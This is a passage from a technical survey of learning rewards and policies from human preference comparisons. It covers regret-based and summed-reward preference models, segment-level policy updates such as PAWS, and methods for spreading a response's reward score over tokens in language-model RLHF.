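Using the scores as a reward is harmless if the best action in every state scores exactly 0. Whatever the discount factor, no policy can then collect more than 0 in total, and only a policy that always takes a best action collects 0. Using the scores this way can even help, because using A* as a reward amounts to potential shaping with V* as the potential, which moves information about the future into the present step. On 100 grid tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the summed-reward model works so well in practice even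 though it describes people poorly.

Problems arise when the learned scores are off by a constant, which comparisons of equally long segments cannot detect. Idling at the handle has an advantage of −1. If the network adds 1.5 to every score, idling earns 0.5 per step, and an agent that maximises the total never opens the door. If it added only 0.5, idling would score −0.5 per step, and the agent would still open the door.

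Knox and colleagues used 90 small grid tasks with simulated regret labels to compare agents that maximised the total score with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the cause was the one the researchers had predicted. Agents that maximised the total score avoided ending the episode if some loop back to the same state had a positive total. If every loop had a negative total, they ended the episode as soon as they could, even in tasks where the best policy keeps going.

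The stopgap of including steps after the end of an episode moves the scores of the best actions towards 0, but not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action removes the problem, since adding a constant to every score does not change which action scores highest. But this is right only if the labels follow regret. If they follow summed reward, the agent takes the largest immediate reward and ignores later ones. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual training of chat models avoids this problem because it treats each reply as a single decision. Robot training still requires a choice between the two assumptions, and PAWS, for example, is designed to learn an advantage.

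### Learning the policy directly

If the labels already contain the optimal advantage, one can skip the reward network. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. The optimal policy π* then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

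where α sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy. With σ⁺ for the preferred segment and σ⁻ for the rejected one, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. The method learns no reward function and no Q-values. It has no free constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that it recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited preference labels based on regret.

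The problem of assigning credit within a segment remains, however. Apart from the discount factor, the loss gives equal weight to the log-probability of every action in the preferred segment. If that segment contains a blunder, training makes the blunder more likely too, until other comparisons correct it. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that with limited labels many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. They therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor below one, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

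The experiments used six Meta-World tasks, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labelled 64-step segments by estimated regret. With one comparison for every two segments, the method beat a summed-reward baseline in five of the six tasks with the robot's state as input, and roughly matched it with camera images. On images, the method trained 1.6 times faster than the baseline and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

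Results were mixed on the human labels from the Preference Transformer project. Averaged over four locomotion data sets, contrastive preference learning scored 85, Preference Transformer 88 and the summed-reward baseline 80. Contrastive preference learning scored well above Preference Transformer on one Hopper data set (109 against 87) but well below it on one Walker data set (48 against 77). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker labels do not follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance.

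Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that contrastive preference learning uses the wrong quantity. Its score assumes that the agent acts optimally after each step, but the recordings come from agents that did not. Suppose an arm grasps the handle well and then usually drops it. The grasp has an optimal advantage of 0, yet the behaviour it belongs to falls well short of the best. Without knowing which policy made a recording, a learner may put the bad result down to chance. Cho and colleagues therefore define the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy that made the recording, and show that

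$$-\text{regret} = \alpha\big(\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a)\big)$$

The second term measures how far π departs from the optimal policy over the steps that follow. In practice, the method estimates this term from the next few steps of the same segment. If it uses no such steps, the method reduces to contrastive preference learning.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the same six Meta-World tasks, with one comparison per segment. The mixed recordings come from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%.

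| Method | Recordings at 50% success | Mixed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred segments | 55 | 44 |
| Summed-reward baseline | 69 | 58 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 51 | 40 |
| Policy-labeled preference learning | 72 | 66 |

Policy-labeled preference learning did best on average, with about 6% of the baseline's parameters, though the baseline did better at opening the door and sliding a plate. More surprisingly, contrastive preference learning did worse than the summed-reward baseline in all six tasks under both conditions, and on average did worse than even plain imitation. Cho and colleagues used the same recordings as Hejna and colleagues but computed the regret labels in a simpler way, and they say their labels may be noisier. The earlier advantage of contrastive preference learning may therefore depend on unusually accurate regret labels, which people are unlikely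 to supply.

Recordings often lack information about the policy that produced them. Cho and colleagues tried assuming that each segment came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This hurt results only slightly when all the recordings came from similar policies, but a lot when they came from a mix of policies. Contrastive preference learning is still in use, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on both it and the regret model.

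### Teaching people to judge by a model

Researchers can try to influence people to choose as a preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the delivery task and randomly assigned participants to groups. One group saw or learned about summed reward, another saw or learned about regret, and a control group did neither. The researchers then measured whether the first two groups' choices fitted the intended model better than the control group's did.

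| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, since nobody knows them in a real application. Teaching people to judge by either measure worked about as well as displaying the numbers when the game stayed the same. When the game changed to one with a spaceship, people trained on regret followed it no more closely than the control group did. They also reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than people trained on summed reward, so fatigue is a plausible reason.

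The reworded questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so good decisions could turn out badly. In that experiment, the decision-making question had no significant effect. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to outcomes but shifted people significantly towards regret.

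In the spaceship game, the untrained control group followed regret more closely than the group trained on summed reward followed summed reward. This is stronger evidence that people judge by regret than the small gap in the 2022 losses, although it comes from ten people per group. In the delivery game, people trained on summed reward gave labels that fitted the summed-reward model better, but the rewards learned from those labels led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward labels can determine. A better fit between people and a model is therefore not enough if the labels carry too little information about the reward.

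### Human and simulated teachers

Similar disagreements appear on robot tasks. Kim and colleagues compared their own labels for the Preference Transformer experiments with those of a program that summed the task reward, and the two often disagreed in every group of tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the person considered which way the robot was heading, and the program did not. This is consistent with regret, but also with any other model in which people look beyond the rewards in the clip. The standard per-step network also scored lower on locomotion tasks when trained on the human labels than on the program's, though one unstable Hopper data set explains much of that gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated teachers, such as this program, can be misleading.

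The disagreement affects tests with simulated teachers in two ways. First, the teacher's labels can lack information that a person would give. If the only reward comes at the goal, a teacher that sums rewards rates a segment that moves towards the goal the same as one that moves away. Second, a test favours the method that makes the same assumption as the teacher. This applies to contrastive and policy-labeled preference learning too, since their simulated teachers estimated regret. Testing the assumption itself requires human labels, and the human data sets in this field are small.

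### The case for summed reward

The main objection to the regret model is that people would have to know the best possible behaviour to judge by regret, and engineers often train agents precisely because nobody knows it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure at the right end of a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around prefers to see the robot leave on the left. A learner that assumes the person judges by regret and has correct beliefs infers that the left edge itself carries a large reward.

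Marklund and Van Roy propose to keep the summed reward and add the person's own estimate of what comes next:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits r and V together, so the false belief about the grid ends up in V and r still describes the goal. They prove that, under two axioms about the person's preferences, any r and V that perfectly fit the choices contain a reward that ranks long-run outcomes as the person does. The result also holds if people judge by summed reward alone, since V can then be zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice. Assmus and colleagues take a similar approach for a similar reason. Their teacher only has to guess how the agent in the clip will continue, not how an ideal agent would.

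These models can make different predictions from regret. In the door example, the approach scores −3 − 2 = −5 and the retreat −2 − 3 = −5, so the formula predicts an even split, while regret predicts 95% for the approach. The predictions differ because regret subtracts the value of the starting state, and the retreat started from a better one. An experiment with people could distinguish the two, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not include this model in theirs.

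Summed reward is also much simpler to use. To compute regret, a learner needs the optimal values for its current reward function, and these values change whenever that function is updated. In 2022, Knox and colleagues approximated them from a set of policies prepared in advance, on small grids where rewards were weighted sums of known features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, several of whom had proposed the regret model, concede that summed reward remains appealing because it is simple and much research builds on it. In the human study, summed reward also led to near-optimal driving when there were enough labels.

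Finally, a reward can stay correct when the environment changes. If someone replaces the door with one that opens inwards, a reward for an open door is still correct, but an advantage function that favours pulling is wrong. This is a reason to learn the target reward itself, even where the advantage would train the same policy faster. Using the summed-reward formula does not guarantee that the network learns it. If people judge by regret, the standard network still learns something close to an advantage, which also becomes outdated when the door changes.

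## Keeping credit at the level of the segment

Most of the methods so far, whether they assume people judge by reward or by regret, train a network on the sum of its scores over a segment and then use its score for each single step. Taranovic and colleagues argue against using the single-step scores at all. Their method, PAWS, learns an advantage from comparisons, as the regret model suggests, but uses whole segments both to learn from the teacher and to train the policy.

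Taranovic and colleagues attribute unreliable step scores only partly to missing step labels, the usual explanation. They also blame a mismatch between how the network trains and how the policy uses it. A transformer that reads a whole segment at once has never had to score an isolated step. An ordinary network that takes one step at a time receives familiar inputs, but it was trained only to make its outputs add up correctly over a segment. With either network, the segment scores remain usable without further labels. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) state the same principle for language models, that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward.

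### From scored segments to a policy

PAWS works from a fixed set of recorded segments. The program first trains the network with the Bradley–Terry model, using the summed advantage A(σ) as the score of a segment σ. It then looks for a new distribution over segments that has the highest average score but stays within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recorded distribution p_D. The solution is

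$$p^*(\sigma) \propto p_D(\sigma)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where λ is a positive number that depends on the permitted divergence. Segments with high scores become more common, while segments that nobody recorded keep a probability of zero.

Finally, the program fits the policy to the reweighted segments. The starting states and the physics of the environment do not depend on the policy, so they drop out of the calculation. What remains is a weighted form of imitation, in which the policy π maximises

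$$\sum_{\sigma} \exp\!\Big(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\Big) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

All actions in a segment have the same weight. A step update would use A(s_t, a_t) instead of A(σ), so that each action has its own weight.

The three rewards that explained the first door comparison equally well show the difference. In the table, they are used as advantage scores, with λ set to 1.

| Scores | Step update: weight of the grasp | Step update: weight of the pull | PAWS: preferred segment | PAWS: rejected segment |
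|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Rival | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Grasp only | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |

PAWS trains the same policy from this pair whichever scores the network has learned. The choice of scores does matter for other segments. Four idle steps, for example, have a weight of 1 under the target and 7.4 under the rival, so PAWS needs enough comparisons to get the sums right. But it imitates segments from the comparison data, so it seldom depends on the scores of unfamiliar segments. Adding a constant to every step's score does no harm, because it multiplies the weights of equally long segments by the same factor.

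The value of λ determines how selective the imitation is. Take the two segments from the regret example, the approach with a summed advantage of −1 and the retreat with −4. If λ is 1, the approach has 20 times the weight of the retreat. If λ is 3, it has 2.7 times the weight. Taranovic and colleagues choose λ through the effective number of samples,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

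where w_i is the weight of segment i. For the two door segments, this number is 1.1 when λ is 1 and 1.6 when λ is 3, and it approaches 2 as the weights become equal. The program searches for the λ that gives a chosen share of the data, 10% on Meta-World and 30% in locomotion. With 500 comparisons, 10% means that the segments from about 50 of them do most of the work.

In a test on three tasks, a 10% share worked best with 500 comparisons, but a much larger share worked better with 50. The main experiments used 10% in both cases, so their results with 50 comparisons may understate what PAWS can do.

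### Segment updates against step updates

For each of ten Meta-World tasks, Taranovic and colleagues saved a policy at four stages of training and recorded the same amount of data from each version. The four door-opening versions succeeded in 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of attempts. A program compared 64-step segments by the probability of their recorded actions under the best of the four versions, which reflects the advantage of those actions. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

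| Method | What trains the policy | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Recorded actions | 46 | 57 |
| Contrastive preference learning | Comparisons directly | 43 | 68 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Learned advantage of each step | 49 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | Learned reward of each step | 50 | 74 |
| Step update, ordinary network | Learned advantage of each step | 40 | 67 |
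| Step update, transformer | Learned advantage of each step | 44 | 63 |
| PAWS, ordinary network | Summed advantage of each segment | 51 | 78 |
| PAWS, transformer | Summed advantage of each segment | 52 | 78 |

The last four rows are the best evidence for the diagnosis, because only the network and the use of its scores differ. Segment updates outperformed step updates by 11 to 15 points with 500 comparisons and by 8 to 11 points with 50. The largest gain was in opening the door, where the transformer's success rate rose from 64% to 96% with 500 comparisons. The two kinds of update did about equally well at pulling a lever.

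The other rows support the diagnosis less strongly. Preference Transformer uses step rewards, yet with 500 comparisons it came within five points of PAWS and clearly beat both step updates. With 50 comparisons, it nearly matched PAWS, and plain imitation beat both versions of PAWS on three tasks (opening a drawer, pulling a lever and inserting a peg). Contrastive preference learning needs no scoring network, so it has no step scores to misuse, but it only matched the better step update. Avoiding the mismatch is therefore not enough by itself. In four locomotion tasks, at least one version of PAWS earned the highest return with either number of comparisons.

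Taranovic and colleagues also checked whether the policies had learned which actions mattered. They took 1,000 segments per task and ranked the actions in each by their probability under the best recorded policy and under the trained policy. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for segment updates and 0.05 for step updates. Segment updates give every action in a segment equal weight, but they still led to a better ranking, probably because similar actions recur in many segments and those that appear mostly in good segments gain more weight overall.

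A correlation of 0.22 is still low, and it is a weak indicator of success. When the task was sweeping an object into a hole, PAWS had a correlation of zero, although the policy succeeded in 74% of attempts. When the task was pulling a lever, its correlation was −0.26, worse than the −0.10 for step updates.

Ten non-authors also labelled 50 pairs each for two tasks, and each training run used one person's labels. In the door-opening task, PAWS succeeded in 86% of attempts with the ordinary network and 82% with the transformer, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation. In the button-pressing task, PAWS was hardly better than Preference Transformer, succeeding in 56% of attempts with the ordinary network and 57% with the transformer, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer and 45% for plain imitation. The experiment did not include the step updates, so it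 tests PAWS as a whole rather than the effect of scoring segments.

### The effect of segment length

If the mismatch causes the trouble, step updates should get worse as segments get longer. Taranovic and colleagues trained with both kinds of update on 1,000 segments of different lengths. They used more comparisons for shorter segments, such as 20,000 at 32 steps and 10,000 at 64, so that the network always saw about the same number of steps. The two updates are identical when segments are one step long. As segments got longer, the success rate of step updates fell sharply up to about 16 steps and then stayed low, while that of PAWS was much more stable. Longer segments came with fewer labels, but this cannot explain the difference between the updates, because both had the same labels.

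A second experiment kept the trained network fixed. The transformer learned from 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and the program then cut the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update. The success rate was 78% with pieces of 64 steps, 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. Halving the segments lowered the success rate only slightly, but at 8 steps most of the advantage over step updates was gone.

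With other methods, long segments do not necessarily harm the learned reward. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives at once from comparisons, still worked with shorter segments but did somewhat better with longer ones, possibly because they gave the reward network more context. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also predicted that longer segments would help, but its walker experiments gave similar results with 25 and 200 steps in most cases, perhaps because walking is repetitive and a short clip contains most of the relevant information.

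The effect of segment length also depends on the kind of label. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divided simulated episodes into 1 to 24 equal segments. With yes-or-no labels, the learner lost less return when the segments were shorter. With numerical sums, segment length made little difference. These results agree with the earlier theory of Du and colleagues. They concern how much information a label provides, whereas Taranovic and colleagues measured what happens when the policy uses the resulting scores.

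Assmus and colleagues compared segments with complete episodes. Their method, SP3O, multiplies the estimated difference between two segments by the change in the probability of each segment's whole sequence of actions. They matched the total number of steps the simulated teacher saw. As episodes of a swimming task grew longer, SP3O improved, while three methods that compare complete episodes got worse. But SP3O estimated each difference from 50 simulated answers to the same question, which would be expensive to collect from people.

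### Segments of steady quality

Each recording behind PAWS came from a single policy, so the actions in a segment were mostly either all skilled or all clumsy. The segment's score is therefore a good estimate of the quality of each action in it, and summing the step scores mainly reduces noise. Suppose a skilled policy's actions have an advantage of −0.1 each and a clumsy policy's −0.5, and the network's score for a step has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The policies differ by only 0.4 on a single step, much less than the error. Over 64 steps, the difference grows to 25.6, while the standard deviation of the summed error grows only to 8 if the errors are independent.

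This would also explain why success fell as the program cut the segments into shorter pieces. The experiments therefore don't show whether step scores are unreliable because of the mismatch or are just noisy, in which case adding up any 64 of them would help when the steps are equally good.

If every segment instead contained 32 skilled and 32 clumsy actions, all segments would have about the same score. PAWS would then imitate every action equally, while accurate step scores could still pick out the skilled ones. In a less extreme case, during the approach to the door, the arm first knocks a cup and then reaches the handle. These steps have advantages of −1 and 0, so with λ at 1 a correct step update would give the second 2.7 times the weight of the first, but PAWS gives them equal weight.

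Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies independently from one action to the next, as in the recordings that Hejna and colleagues made by adding random noise to an expert's actions. They consider their own data more realistic because people who steer a robot by remote control differ in skill. That is plausible for comparisons between operators, but a skilled operator can still lose the handle once, and someone comparing clips may choose the other one for that reason.

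### When step scores can guide a policy

There is also a theoretical reason not to dismiss step scores. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies rewards fitted to the totals of complete episodes. If an approach to a door and a pull always occur together, an error in the reward for the approach can go undetected because an opposite error in the reward for the pull cancels it. But if the recordings contain many ways of reaching the handle and many ways of continuing from there, a reward that gets all the totals right must make nearly the same error on every approach and the opposite error on every continuation. The errors then still cancel when a new policy combines an approach and a continuation that never occurred together in the recordings. Jia and colleagues prove that the learned reward therefore predicts a new policy's return well, given enough data covering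 the states and actions that policy uses. The result extends to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

The proof is about the sum of rewards along a policy's path, which Q-learning also estimates. A step update uses each step's score separately, so errors on different steps cannot cancel. This may be why both methods based on Q-learning did better than the step updates in the Meta-World tests.

The data requirement can be severe. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, bound the lost return, up to logarithmic factors, by

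$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of recorded episodes and H is their length. C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state-action pair more often than the recordings do. With a reward label at every step, the bound has one fewer factor of H. For 64-step episodes, learning from totals can therefore take about 4,000 times as many episodes in the worst case. The bound for comparisons depends on H and C in the same way, apart from constants of the preference model. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth for totals, even in an example with two actions and no randomness in the environment. Such guarantees are very weak with only five hundred comparisons, so the scepticism about step scores can be justified in practice even if the scores are correct given unlimited data.

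*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reward network overestimates the reward of one step, and Q-learning joins the start of one recording to the end of another to reach that step. The resulting path is worse than the best recorded one. The paper's policy therefore begins by imitating recordings with high total returns, and training gradually gives more weight to Q-values based on step rewards.

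This keeps some of the benefit of joining recordings, which lets an agent combine a good grasp from one with a good pull from another. PAWS learns both parts well only if the segments containing them score highly as a whole.

### Consequences for methods that estimate importance

PAWS provides a baseline for methods that estimate state importance, since their weights have to work better than equal weights within each segment. When quality is steady throughout a segment, equal weights are close to correct, and estimated weights can easily add errors. Importance estimates are more useful when a single grasp or slip decides the comparison.

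The diagnosis also applies less directly to Hindsight PRIOR than to the standard method. Hindsight PRIOR's auxiliary loss gives the reward network a target for every step, so training constrains the individual step scores that the policy later uses, though those targets may be wrong.

Taranovic and colleagues did not compare PAWS with Hindsight PRIOR experimentally. They note in their discussion of related work that Hindsight PRIOR relies on new interaction with the environment and needs substantially more data. They similarly object that Hindsight Preference Learning depends on a large unlabelled data set. Preference Transformer is thus the only method with learned importance weights in their tests. For future work, they suggest adding learned weights within each segment, for example from attention, while keeping the training and the policy update at the segment level. A useful test would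 need segments that mix good and bad actions.

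## Redistributing a response's score over tokens in language models

A chat model's response often mixes good and bad passages, which is when equal weights within a segment work worst. Language models still usually learn from one judgment per response. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response replaces the segment. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula.

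Unlike the robot networks, which add up predicted rewards for single steps, the usual reward model for text reads the finished response y to prompt x and outputs a single score r(x, y). Yet the policy has to change the probability of each token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each policy update small, turns this score into token rewards. The last token receives the whole score, and the other tokens receive only a penalty for departing from the original model. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of the text so far, and changes in its estimate pass credit back to earlier tokens.

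Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each response's score, and divides the difference by a measure of the scores' spread. This gives the response's advantage A, which GRPO assigns to every token in the response.

Several research groups use people's comparisons only to train a reward model that scores whole responses. In their view, a separate rule can then divide each score among the tokens without further labels.

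### One score over four tokens

Suppose a model writes the film review "Slow start. Great ending." and the reward model scores it 2. Each word counts as one token, and the full stops don't count. "Slow" lowers the score by 1, "start" has no effect, "great" raises the score by 2, and "great" and "ending" together add another 1. The table shows five ways to distribute the score over the tokens, using made-up attention and token weights.

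| Rule | Slow | start | Great | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Sentence, then token | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Every row adds up to 2, so by RUDDER's argument the best policy stays the same if there is no discounting.

### Splitting by attention

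Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the attention weights that the reward model computes anyway. Token t receives

$$\tilde r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

Here α_t is the share of attention that the reward model's last layer gives to token t when it computes the score, rescaled so the response's shares sum to one. T is the last token, the indicator 𝟙 is 1 at T and 0 elsewhere, and β sets how much of the score the rule spreads over the tokens. The attention row in the table uses β = 1 and weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3.

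Chan and colleagues trained three models with PPO: GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to answer users' requests. On the reviews, training with the attention split reached the single score's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. When the reviews had to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, more runs with the single score failed, but runs with any kind of token reward remained stable. A language model judge preferred the attention-trained assistant's answers to the standard assistant's 69% of the time.

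It is less clear how much of this is due to attention, because an even split also gives every token a reward. On the assistant task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the single score, 6.44 with an even split and 6.55 with attention, so spreading the score out accounts for most of the gain. On the summaries, the three were nearly equal. Attention clearly mattered only on the reviews, where it reached 8.32, compared with 6.60 for the even split and 7.21 for the single score.

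The guarantee about the best policy also provides little information about individual updates. The proof treats the final score as a function of the text so far, but during training the score also depends on what the model writes next. Suppose the model writes "fair" instead of "great", which lowers the score from 2 to 1, and the attention weights stay the same. The rewards for the earlier words "slow" and "start" then fall too. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later. From the third word onwards, these rewards fall from 1.4 to 0.7, so the update reflects a drop of 0.7 instead of 1. Shapley values can cause the same problem because they also depend on the finished text.

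### Splitting by Shapley values

As in Hindsight PRIOR, attention weights cannot credit one part and blame another, so "slow" gets a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, avoid it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players here are the N parts of a response, and part i receives

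$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

P is the set of all parts, and v(S) is the reward model's score when only the parts in S are present and the other positions are blank. The formula averages how much part i changes the score over every possible order of adding the parts. In the review, adding "great" raises the score by 3 if "ending" is already there and by 2 if it is not. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so "great" receives 2.5.

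Shapley values are also less sensitive to the general level of the scores, which comparisons between responses do not determine. If we subtract 3 from every score, the review scores −1 and the attention split gives −0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.3, which makes "great" the most heavily penalised word. SCAR sets the value of an empty response to zero, so the shift takes 0.75 from each word, and "great" still receives 3.5 more than "slow". The critic can learn to expect a constant shift and correct for part of it, but the shift still reverses the order of the attention rewards.

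Scoring every subset of a response's parts takes a lot of computation, because 20 parts have about a million subsets. Cao and colleagues therefore treat phrases or whole sentences as the parts of longer responses. They also use Owen values, an approximation that groups the parts and, when calculating one part's credit, includes or excludes each of the other groups as a whole. The number of scores needed for N parts then grows with N² instead of 2^N.

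They tested SCAR with PPO on the same three kinds of task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for the summaries. The table gives average rewards on test prompts after training. These rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Single score | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Assistant | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

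SCAR also learned faster than the other methods. Language model judges preferred its summaries to those from the single score 61% of the time and to those from the attention split 60% of the time. For the assistant, these figures were 56% and 55%. SCAR's lead was therefore much smaller under these judges than under the training reward. Per hour of computing, SCAR with single tokens did worse than the attention split on the summaries, while SCAR with phrases did better than all the baselines. This comparison used only one run per method.

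The even split gives reason to be cautious about such results. On the assistant task, it beat the single score in 2024 but lost to it in 2025, while on the film reviews it lost in 2024 and won in 2025. Chan and colleagues averaged rewards during training while Cao and colleagues measured them at the end, which may explain part of the difference. The reversals still suggest that the rankings depend on details of the set-up.

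Cao and colleagues illustrate the signed credit with a review of a film whose scenes were "disturbing to sit through" but also "moving". SCAR gave "sit" −1.8 and "moving" +4.0, while the attention split placed much of the reward on the final full stop. SCAR assumes that a reward model can sensibly score a text full of blanks, although it was trained on complete responses.

### First by sentence, then by token

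Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that assigning credit more finely is not always better. People judge sentences, for example whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and dividing a noisy score among single tokens can amplify the noise.

Their method begins by deleting a word from one sentence at a time, in up to three variants per sentence. It records how the score and the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector v_i for each sentence. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the shares follow from

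$$M = V^\top V, \qquad (M\beta)_i = \frac{1}{\beta_i}, \qquad u = M\beta, \qquad R_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\, r(x,y)$$

Here β is a list of positive coefficients, one per sentence, and R_i is the reward for sentence i. The condition on β comes from Nash bargaining, another rule for dividing a joint gain, and it keeps one sentence from receiving nearly all the reward. If the influence vectors are at right angles, u_i is the length of v_i. Suppose "Slow start" lowers the review's score by 1 and "Great ending" raises it by 3. If their vectors have lengths 1 and 3, the sentences receive rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. Because lengths are never negative, "Slow start" gets a positive reward even though it lowers the score.

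A small network then assigns each token t in sentence s a positive number a_{s,t}, and the token's share of the sentence is

$$c_{s,t} = \frac{a_{s,t}}{\sum_k a_{s,k}}$$

The last row of the table comes from shares of 0.6 and 0.4 in one sentence of the review and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. In practice, Chen and colleagues multiply the whole response's advantage by a factor based on the shares and limit how far the factor can differ from 1. They train the policy and the network that sets the shares together.

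Chen and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO on a public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0010 per step with their full method, compared with 0.0113 with a single score per response, 0.0062 with a token-only version and 0.0013 with a sentence-only version. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the average change was still 0.0111 with the single score but had risen to 0.0072 with the full method. By then, the full method had also moved the model further from the original than the single score or the sentence-only version had, so it was not more stable by every measure.

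The next table compares S2T-RLHF with other ways of assigning the score. It shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred S2T-RLHF's answer and the percentage in which the judge preferred the other method's. The rest were ties. The last column shows the other method's time per training step on Gemma 2, where S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds.

| Other method | Gemma 2, larger reward model as judge | Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Seconds per step |
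|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 51 to 40 | 57 to 30 | 11.7 |
| Attention | 49 to 44 | 51 to 32 | 13.2 |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | 46 to 44 | 46 to 36 | 27.0 |

On four further sets of prompts, most of them about safety, S2T-RLHF always beat the single score, but it lost to attention on two sets and to SCAR on one. Bargaining contributed little, as the method won 53.3% of its comparisons with the single score when it used bargaining and 51.4% when it gave every sentence an equal share.

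The clearest support for the warning about noise comes from a run at about three times the usual learning rate. Under both attention and SCAR, the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF kept learning. This was a single illustrative run, and a lower learning rate avoids the problem.

### Changing the split or changing the reward

All three rules leave the reward model unchanged, whereas Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR adds its auxiliary loss while the reward network is still learning. This loss changes the rewards of single steps and, through the shared network, the returns of segments that nobody has compared, so it can correct a wrong ranking or create one. A poor importance estimate can therefore become part of what the agent is trying to achieve. Splitting a finished score does not change how responses are ranked, so a poor split mainly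 makes training slower and less stable.

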